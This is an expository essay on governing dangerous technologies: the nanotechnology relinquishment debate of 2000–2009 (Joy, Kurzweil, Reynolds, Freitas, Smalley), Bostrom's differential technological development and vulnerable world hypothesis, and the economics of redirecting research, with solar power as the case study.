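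Drexler and his two co-authors called the first two absurd, or hoped they would prove absurd, and used the second to make a point about campaigning. Activists who want to stop a technology have a reason to dwell on its military uses and say little about medicine. If they succeed, civilian research loses support while every defence ministry learns that it must not fall behind, which helps to start the arms race the campaign was meant to prevent. The three recommended publicising the dangers and the civilian benefits together, since the benefits give governments a reason to cooperate. Drexler returned to this argument decades later in writing about AI.

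The scenarios illustrate the claim but cannot test it, because their authors chose the endings. A contemporary Publishers Weekly review of *Unbounding the Future* complained that they filled two-thirds of the book and begged at least half of its questions. The comparison between rivalry and cooperation is also uneven, because the cooperative world already has closer trade, stronger military alliances and less secret research before anyone builds an assembler. Those conditions might produce cooperation regardless of what people expected of nanotechnology.

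Even close study of the technology has opposite effects in the two stories. In the cooperative one, the officials who study it most closely see that it could end conflicts over scarce resources. In the story of rivalry, the longer military strategists study it, the more ways they find for the leading power to strike first.

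## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the dispute over nanotechnology, 2000 to 2009

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it reassuring. Physicists then persuaded him that assemblers might never work. In the summer of 1999 another physicist, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that circuits built from single molecules were now practical. Joy reread the book and this time thought Drexler's safeguards naive. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* in April 2000, urged people to relinquish the most dangerous research.

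### Joy's argument

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single engineered germ or replicator can multiply into billions.

Joy also thought the new technologies would be easy to misuse. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected that misusing these technologies would take only knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and thought individuals, not only states, could carry it out. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, in small steps that each seemed sensible, so there would be no obvious moment to stop. He expected assemblers within about 20 years and intelligent robots by 2030.

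Drexler had hoped that active shields would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that a shield might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks its own body. He added, almost without argument, that defences against engineered germs and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. This claim is less convincing, because vaccines and disease monitoring defend against an engineered plague and neither could do as much harm as the plague itself.

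Joy proposed limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" but never listed them, so it is hard to say what he wanted to give up. He thought Golden Rice was probably a good thing, and his main worry about genetic engineering was that someone might create a plague, which suggests a narrow target. But the law professor Glenn Reynolds, in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), cites a 2001 newspaper report that Joy had suggested scientists should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if gene therapy could save a child with cancer.

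Joy thought inspectors could verify relinquishment, though it would be difficult. They would have to examine computer networks as well as laboratories, and companies would need new legal protection for the secrets they revealed. Scientists would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon germ weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention that followed. *Wait a Nano-Second…*, an article on calls to relinquish nanotechnology, cites the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme as a warning against following this example. Joy could reply that the United States was still safer for not inventing weapons that others might copy. However, the convention had no inspectors, so it was a poor model for verification.

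Joy's diagnosis also makes his remedy harder to apply. If a small group needs only knowledge, inspectors have no mine or enrichment plant to watch. Joy himself wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely and cannot be taken back once they are out, and Drexler's had by then been in print for 14 years.

### Kurzweil's case for narrow relinquishment

Joy traced his unease to a conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. Kurzweil replied to the essay in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) and agreed with much of it:

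| Question | Joy | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Are the dangers real? | Yes | Yes, and he often defended Joy against people who called the technologies impossible |
| Could a small group cause a catastrophe? | Yes, with knowledge alone | Yes, because ordinary laboratories would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb |
| Should scientists give anything up? | Yes, whatever is too dangerous | Yes, but only particular devices |
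| Should anyone monitor the work? | Yes, inspectors | Yes, regulators and police, with computer-assisted surveillance |
| Can defences keep up? | No | Probably, with enough effort |

Kurzweil said he and Joy differed on the "granularity" of relinquishment. He objected to giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, which he saw as the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued by many separate projects. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only ones with the expertise.

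This objection is strong for genetic engineering, because the equipment for making a dangerous germ is already common. It is weaker for nanotechnology. Drexler himself wrote in 2003 that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve molecular manufacturing, which would need a large, organised engineering effort. A terrorist group could hardly manage that in secret, although a government might.

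Kurzweil also argued that technology's benefits and dangers depend on the same techniques. He quoted a passage saying that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, then revealed that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Taken literally, the passage would rule out narrow relinquishment too. Kurzweil's position makes sense if people can give up particular devices but can't separate the good and bad parts of a whole field. A medical nanorobot and a replicator that eats plants might need the same chemistry, but an engineer can build the first without building the second.

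Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated that the harm viruses did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. But computer users can survive thousands of small attacks and learn from each, whereas a single escaped replicator might be fatal. Kurzweil expected people to respond much more vigorously to a lethal threat, but that would help only if they had time to do so.

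### The cost of delay

The philosopher Max More replied with more hostility in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought the chance of persuading six billion people to relinquish technologies with such large benefits was practically zero. Like Drexler, he argued that a ban obeyed by only some countries would leave the technology to the ruthless. He also said governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than the technologies Joy wanted to relinquish. This overstates the failure, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But governments could control uranium, and Joy had offered no comparable way to enforce relinquishment.

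More also called relinquishment unethical because people would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He answered Joy's fear of human extinction by saying that extinction was already happening "one by one", through ageing and death. That comparison leaves out everyone who might be born later. More admitted that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival.

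In hindsight, giving up assemblers in 2000 would have led to no deaths so far, because nobody has built one, but giving up genetic engineering would have prevented treatments that doctors now use, including gene therapies for inherited diseases.

Reynolds argued that delay could increase the danger. He expected dangerous uses of nanotechnology to have an advantage at first and defences to catch up later. Joy's limits might hold back the defences and so lengthen "the window of vulnerability", a phrase quoted in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*.

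Whether he was right depends on what the limits slow down, as these invented dates show:

| Policy | Dangerous version arrives | Defence arrives | Period of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| A broad ban that only defenders obey | 2020 | 2045 | 25 years |
| A broad ban that delays everyone equally | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years |
| A limit on the dangerous version alone | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |

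Reynolds assumed something like the second row, in which a ban that everyone obeyed would only postpone the period of danger and a narrow limit could shorten it. He also assumed that a defence would eventually arrive. Foresight Institute's *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons* gives two of his examples: war rockets came before missile interceptors, and biological warfare before antibiotics. But no country can reliably stop a large missile attack, and antibiotics do not work on viruses.

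In his 2003 article Reynolds listed four obstacles to a ban, including the problems of definition and concealment that Drexler had raised:

- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone would permit research that stops just short of them, but a wider ban would cover computer chips and much of biotechnology.
- **Concealment.** Researchers often built the necessary microscopes themselves, so a secret project would look like an ordinary laboratory.
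- **Bureaucracy.** Officials would have to approve any research near the boundary, which would slow harmless work.
- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999% of the research could leave the remainder to hostile states.

The last obstacle is serious if one escaped replicator could destroy everything. For most other weapons, the danger depends partly on how many people get them and how soon, so an imperfect ban can still help.

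Reynolds also opposed keeping nanotechnology a military secret. He cited a physicist who had left the American atomic weapons programme but kept making calculations in his own laboratory. In 1953 the physicist asked the government for a safe to store them in. Because he no longer had security clearance, it was illegal for him to possess his own results or even to have produced them.

Reynolds preferred light regulation based on the recombinant DNA guidelines. But those guidelines mainly prevented accidents, and he thought the real problem with nanotechnology would be abuse.

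### Whether straight-line forecasts mislead

John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research laboratory in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid thought Joy's mistake was to look at technology alone. In *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they argued that technology and society shape each other, so forecasts that simply extend a technical trend will usually be wrong. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted cars with nuclear power plants the size of a typewriter. In 1974 experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

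Joy had written that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid argued that courts, regulators, professional bodies and public opinion acted as brakes. Biotechnology had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years protesters and shoppers had badly damaged the market for GM food. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing an engineered maize called StarLink, then spent hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops.

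This is good evidence that societies can slow a technology, but not that they slow the right ones. Resistance to GM crops also affected Golden Rice, which Joy thought worth having. Social resistance also doesn't work well against research in secret laboratories.

Brown and Duguid also denied that replication would continue unchecked. They argued that every replicator depends on its surroundings, and that the first artificial ones would be too fragile to survive outside a laboratory. This supports deliberately keeping artificial replicators fragile, but not assuming that all of them will be, since biologists now fear that mirror bacteria could thrive outdoors.

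Their own forecasts about machines proved too cautious. They thought robots would lack common sense for a long time, and that computer scientists were almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. AI systems now converse fluently and write much of the world's new software. Social forces can make a technical forecast too bold, but sceptics can also underestimate technical progress.

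Brown and Duguid did not want people to ignore Joy. They hoped that his warning would prompt the action needed to prove him wrong.

### Rules for replicators

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson, was already drafting rules of the kind Kurzweil wanted. Drexler, Reynolds and ten others had begun work on them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate "in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

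To enforce this, designers could use the artificial "vitamins" that Drexler had already proposed, or program a device to stop working on a fixed date. They could also use the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which a device would receive its instructions from a central transmitter instead of carrying them. Any device that did carry instructions would store them encrypted, so that one copying error would scramble the whole plan. This would prevent evolution, which relies on small errors that leave a working organism.

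Joy joined a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, so that riskier work would cost more. He may therefore have disagreed with the drafters less in practice than the published quarrel suggests. But the drafters did reject a broad ban, agreeing with Reynolds that even a nearly perfect one would fail.

The guidelines were voluntary, although the drafters hoped they would eventually become specific enough to enforce by law. Like Drexler's earlier safeguards, they offered little protection against a deliberate attack, and nobody has been able to test them on an assembler. A later version added scorecards for companies to rate their own compliance, and Neil Jacobstein was still revising the text in 2006, in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006).

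### How fast a runaway replicator could spread

Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how serious the threat was in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If food and space never ran short, a single replicator weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg could turn all the carbon in living things into 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of copies in

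100 s × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 s,

or about two hours. Wind would take weeks to carry the replicators round the world from one place, but an attacker could release them in thousands of places at once.

Heat sets a tighter limit on how fast replicators could convert living matter. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules. Converting all living matter, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, would then release 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth warmed by 4 °C, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than usual and take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months, to shed that heat. Completing the conversion in four months would warm the planet by nearly 20 °C. Freitas concluded that satellites could detect an outbreak early enough for people to stop it.

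This conclusion depends heavily on the replicators being inefficient. Drexler had suggested that molecular machines might in theory waste only a thousandth as much energy. Such machines could finish the conversion in about 14 hours with the same 4 °C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, but his result applies only to the machines he could foresee. To stop an outbreak once it was detected, he relied on fleets of defensive nanorobots, which, like the replicators, do not exist.

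Freitas thought such replicators were highly unlikely to arise by accident, but he still called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial organisms that could forage for themselves. He would have allowed computer simulations and ordinary biological research. Freitas supported nanotechnology, and he proposed this clearly limited form of relinquishment in the same month as Joy's essay.

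### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley argued against assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He said an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a reaction happens. They would also be too sticky to let go of an atom they had picked up.

Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter, and a chemists' magazine printed four letters between them as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would work much as enzymes do in living cells, by bringing together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are bonded to one another.

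Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal with them. If Drexler meant to work without water, he would need an equally precise kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Tiny conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

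Smalley's original objection does not apply to the machine Drexler described, which has no fingers for handling single atoms. His later objection, that precise chemistry needs water, was stronger because Drexler had calculations but no working example. Scientists have since placed carbon atoms on cold silicon in the way Drexler had in mind. Precise chemistry without water is therefore possible in at least one case, though there may be very few others.

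### Why the American programme kept its distance

The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in December 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for research. An early House version of the bill provided for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law replaced this with a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) describes American policy at the time as excluding Drexler's approach.

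Fear probably contributed to the dispute. Baum writes that Smalley, a leading advocate of the national research programme, believed talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it. Baum cites Joy's essay and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a swarm of escaped nanorobots. In his last letter, Smalley accused Drexler and his allies of frightening children.

Companies and researchers also had an interest in keeping the money for work they could do soon. Mark Modzelewski, who ran a trade group for nanotechnology companies, dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies". Yet according to The New Atlantis (2004), lawmakers had those ideas in mind when they discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, not products such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, the field benefited from Drexler's promises even though its leaders rejected his plan.

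Neither motive shows that Smalley's technical doubts were insincere, and a programme can reasonably decline to fund something that its leading chemists think impossible. The best evidence for technical difficulty is that no other country has built an assembler. American politics cannot explain this, since any government that believed Drexler would have had good reason to try. Technical doubt therefore probably explains most of the lack of progress. Fear and self-interest better explain why Congress dropped even a study, which could have cheaply settled some of the doubt.

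The rest of the field still drew criticism after disowning assemblers. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM seeds, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It was concerned about particles already in products such as sunscreen, because scientists knew little about their health effects. Reynolds dismissed calls for a moratorium as mostly a way to attract attention and quoted one supporter who had admitted this.

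No government imposed the moratorium. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering rejected it after an inquiry for the British government, but they advised factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles as hazardous until researchers knew more. The risk they addressed was much smaller than the one Joy had warned about, but scientists could test the particles and change the advice in light of the results.

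### What balanced information did to opinion

Those who worried about a public backlash had little idea how the public would react. Surveys in the United States found that most people knew almost nothing about nanotechnology, and that those who had heard of it were more favourable towards it. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as people learned more, a version of the knowledge-deficit view.

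Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. They questioned roughly 1,800 American adults. One group read only a brief description of nanotechnology. The other also read two paragraphs of equal length, one about possible benefits and one about possible risks. The researchers had measured whether participants favoured or distrusted social hierarchy, and whether they put individual freedom or collective welfare first.

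Without the extra information, about 61% of people in each of two groups with opposing values thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. With it, the figure rose to about 86% among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, and fell to about 23% among those who favoured equality and collective welfare. Both groups read the same text, but each seemed to give more weight to the parts that suited its general view of industry and regulation.

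The experiment also suggests why the surveys had misled people. Americans who were already interested in nanotechnology tended to be less worried about other technologies too, so they may have been optimistic about nanotechnology before they learned much about it.

The experiment used a short text rather than a public debate, and it did not show how long the effect lasted. Nanotechnology has not divided Americans as nuclear power did, perhaps because most never paid it much attention. But the result is evidence against expecting a balanced leaflet to produce agreement, and it gives campaigners on both sides reason to consider who delivers their message.

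### Later judgements of feasibility

Outside reviewers have not settled whether molecular manufacturing is possible. Open Philanthropy compared the two main official assessments in about 2015. The Royal Society's inquiry was dismissive and reported seeing no evidence for such machines in peer-reviewed work. But it covered the subject in only a couple of pages, and may have been judging the free-roaming assemblers of Drexler's first book rather than his later plan for small factories.

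A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined molecular manufacturing in 2006 at the request of Congress. It found no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably how fast, accurate or efficient molecular factories might be. It recommended funding experiments to find out. About a decade later, Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort on molecular manufacturing, although the national nanotechnology programme was receiving $1.5 billion a year.

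Most of the five specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought some form of the technology plausible in principle. They disagreed about how many materials it could handle and how soon it might arrive. The physicist Richard Jones blamed slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, while Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology could work. Joy's forecast of assemblers within 20 years proved wrong. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) predicted them by the 2020s, which also looks too early.

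The specialists also doubted Joy's claim that the decisive breakthrough could come suddenly. They thought that someone who watched the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless a government ran a large secret project. If they are right, governments can wait for clearer signs before deciding whether to restrict assemblers. But Joy warns in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Regulation?* that it is too late to legislate once people with "dollars signs in their eyes" dominate an industry.

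## Changing the order in which technologies arrive, 2002 to 2026

In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Bill Joy and his critics had argued mainly about whether anyone should build dangerous machines, but Bostrom was more interested in which technologies should come first. Drexler had already wanted defences against replicators to come as early as possible, and Bostrom applied the idea to technology in general.

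### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban could work for ozone-destroying chemicals because a few violations do limited damage, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban covered nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. People could still influence how fast each technology advanced, and perhaps which arrived first.

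In biotechnology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted working defences before many independent powers could attack. He also wanted superintelligence early, because it could speed up work on those defences. Superintelligence was dangerous too, but he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually.

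The proposal could be as harsh as a ban. If assemblers arrived before any defence against replicators, Bostrom wanted nations to jointly restrict the use of assemblers and, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused.

### Why order matters even if every technology arrives

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed the technology completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. He first proposed it in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*.

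The conjecture resembles the inevitability argument of Barnett and colleagues, but it is weaker because it leaves open the order and dates of technologies' arrival. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites Charles Babbage, who was designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s. London's Science Museum completed one of his machines in 1991, which fits the conjecture. But Babbage's contemporaries could probably have built it with their own tools, so it could have been finished more than a century earlier.

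A small example shows why dates matter. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and a complete defence in year 12, with a 5% chance of disaster in each year between them. The chance of disaster is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | 9.75% |
| Defence comes two years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |
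| Danger comes two years later | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0% |
| Both come two years later | Year 12 | Year 14 | 9.75% |
| All progress is twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 6 | 5% |
| All progress is half as fast | Year 20 | Year 24 | 18.5% |

Both technologies eventually exist in every row, so every row is consistent with the completion conjecture. Bringing the defence forward by two years or delaying the danger by two years removes the risk, but delaying both only postpones the disaster.

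The last two rows show why Bostrom could welcome superintelligence as a way to shorten the gap. The physicist Michael Nielsen disputes this in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), pointing out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. The example also assumes that haste does not raise the yearly risk, which is examined in later models of the best speed.

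The result in the example also depends on the defence being perfect. If it only cut the yearly risk from 5% to 1%, the chance of disaster over the next 50 years would still be about 40%. Changing the order would then give people more time, but not permanent safety.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

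Bostrom classes nuclear weapons as a grey ball, a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilization, because bomb fuel is hard to make. He imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and people would have begun destroying cities.

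Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
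- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

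He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs from household materials | Policing that intercepts nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | Whoever strikes first in a nuclear war survives | Global governance |
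| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation that covers every country |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution by everyone with access to it |

The American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 is a historical parallel to the hidden risk. Physicists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A similar mistake about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

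Bostrom turns to surveillance to address Type 1 risks. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, the world has about 8,000 such people. Punishment would not deter them all, and persuasion would not help much because a fraction of them could still do enough damage. Bostrom thinks halving their number might cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%.

Police would therefore have to catch people while they were preparing an attack. In the system Bostrom imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

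Domestic surveillance would not stop a government that wanted to strike first, or make a reluctant government monitor its own citizens. For those cases, Bostrom considers an institution strong enough to compel states, which he says could be a democratic world government or a single dominant superpower.

He admits that these powers could protect tyrants from rebellion and that a bad world government might never fall. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth that risk. Waiting for a clear threat might leave only days to act, so he considers building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly unused. But a later government could still switch it on. Judging his argument requires comparing the chance of a black ball with the chance of a permanent tyranny, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

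Differential development does not fit Bostrom's original urn metaphor, in which the colour of every ball is a surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their colours, and ties some together so that drawing one pulls out others. He accepts that better timing cannot solve a lasting problem, such as a weapon against which no adequate defence is possible.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes an extreme case, a cheap recipe for creating a large black hole on the Earth's surface. Nielsen considers it implausible, but if it existed, suppressing the research that led to it would probably be the only protection, and the supporters of relinquishment would be right about technologies like it.

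### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Most technologies give more room for choice. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's principle into a scheme for funders, regulators and companies. They start with a technology that increases risk and look for others that could reduce it:

| Category | How it reduces the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
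| Safety technology | It modifies the risky technology | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | It leaves the risky technology unchanged but reduces the harm | Encryption that quantum computers cannot break |
| Substitute technology | It provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar panels in place of coal plants |

Some technologies fit more than one category. Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, calls seat belts defensive, although carmakers build them into the car. The scheme is most useful for working out whose cooperation a technology needs. A safety technology needs the help of the people who run the dangerous technology, and they may not want the safeguard. The American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, and Sandberg mentions claims that officers set the codes to all zeros.

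Some defences can be developed before the technology they protect against. Quantum computers powerful enough to break today's common encryption would expose bank records and state secrets, so mathematicians have been preparing replacements. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three replacement standards in August 2024, before anyone had built such a machine. The defence has to come years before the machines because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later, and even the 2024 standards may be too late for some secrets.

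Sandberg also gives a reason to expect more success from speeding up protection than from slowing danger. Suppose 20 laboratories are considering a harmful project and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The same effect is an advantage when the project is protective. If each of 20 funders has only a 5% chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them pays for it.

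Sandbrink and colleagues accept that delay is difficult when many actors are developing a technology. They suggest that international organisations may have the most leverage, in a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about safety technologies. The post's writer worries that large institutions would gain power in the process. The 2024 journal version of the work, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, gives the approach that new name but keeps the three categories.

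Clean energy is their main evidence that the approach can work. Governments deliberately promoted low-emission technologies to replace fossil fuels, and economists have a detailed theory of when such a push can succeed.

### Why research follows the leading technology

Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous set out that theory in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, an economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, which can replace each other to some degree. Scientists choose which to improve, and they go where an invention will earn more. Three things affect that choice:

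1. **Price.** The less advanced input is scarcer and more expensive, which makes improving it more rewarding.
2. **Market size.** An invention for the larger sector has more customers.
3. **Existing knowledge.** Scientists build on earlier work, so the same effort adds more in the sector that is already ahead.

If the two inputs are good substitutes, buyers desert the expensive one, so the effects of market size and existing knowledge outweigh the effect of price. Research then goes to the dirty sector because it is ahead, which puts it further ahead. The central relation, slightly simplified, is

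*R* = (1 + *s*) × (1 + *t*)ᵉ × (*C* ÷ *D*)ᵏ, where *k* = (1 − *a*)(*e* − 1).

*R* is the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research, so scientists choose clean research when *R* is above 1. *C* and *D* are the productivity levels of the clean and dirty sectors. *s* is a subsidy for clean research, and *t* is a carbon tax, as a share of the dirty input's price. The elasticity *e* measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs, and *a* is machines' share of production costs.

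Take *e* = 3 and *a* = ⅓, which makes *k* equal to 4/3, and suppose the clean sector is half as productive as the dirty one. Without any policy, *R* is 0.5 to the power of 4/3, or about 0.40. Clean research earns 40% as much as dirty research, so nobody does it. A government could change this in several ways:

| Policy | Carbon tax needed | Research subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy alone | None | 152% |
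| Tax alone | 36% | None |
| Both together | 20% | 46% |

Once scientists switch to clean research, the clean sector starts to gain on the dirty sector. If its productivity grows by 2% a year while the dirty sector's stays flat, it catches up after 35 years. *R* then stays above 1 without a subsidy, because clean research has the larger market and the better starting point. The subsidy is temporary, since it can end without reversing the switch, but it may last several decades.

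If the government does nothing for ten years, the clean sector takes over 20 years later than it otherwise would. The dirty sector moves another ten years ahead during the wait, and the clean sector then needs ten extra years to catch up.

Acemoglu and colleagues favour combining a carbon tax with a research subsidy because each corrects a different problem. The tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do now, while the subsidy rewards inventors for helping later inventors, which the market does not. A government that used only the tax would have to set it high enough to redirect research as well, which would reduce consumption more than necessary.

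A temporary push is enough only if the inputs are close substitutes. In the model, *e* must be at least 1 ÷ (1 − *a*), which is 1.5 in the example. If *e* is lower, growth in the clean sector also increases demand for the dirty input, so pollution keeps rising unless the government intervenes permanently.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. A 2016 study of car patents from 80 countries, by Aghion, Hemous and three colleagues, found that companies facing higher fuel prices patented more electric and hybrid technology and less petrol-engine technology. Companies and places with a history of clean invention also tended to produce more of it. But the model assumes that a government knows which technology is clean, and that each sector learns only from itself. The second assumption does not always hold, since solar companies learned a great deal from makers of computer chips.

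### How solar power became cheap

Bell Laboratories in New Jersey made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The cells were so expensive that satellites were their first important market. Solar modules still cost about $106 per watt in 1976, in 2019 dollars, according to Our World in Data. By 2019 they cost $0.38, and by 2025 Chinese factories were selling them for around $0.10.

Sandberg describes the pattern as a 20% fall in price each time the total number of modules ever shipped doubles. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, the price is about 11% of where it began (0.8¹⁰). Governments can therefore change when a technology becomes cheap. Ten doublings take 30 years if the total doubles every three years, but 20 if subsidies make it double every two.

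The calculation assumes that production causes the fall in price. But cheaper modules also lead to more production, and some of the improvement came from research that would have happened anyway. In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes of the fall between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research mattered most, though larger factories contributed almost as much after 2001. They credited much of the fall to policies that created markets, because the prospect of sales led companies to invest in both research and larger factories.

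No single government planned the whole sequence. Gregory Nemet, who studies energy policy, traces it through several countries in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019):

- The United States paid for much of the early research and bought panels for satellites. It expanded the effort after the 1973 oil crisis and cut it in the 1980s.
- Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994.
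- Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners of solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, far above the market price.
- China built huge factories to supply Germany and other European customers, then created a large market of its own after 2011.

German households paid for the guarantee through a surcharge on their electricity bills. The surcharge peaked at about 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, and the government abolished it in 2022. Much of the benefit went to people in other countries, who could buy cheap panels without having paid for the early ones.

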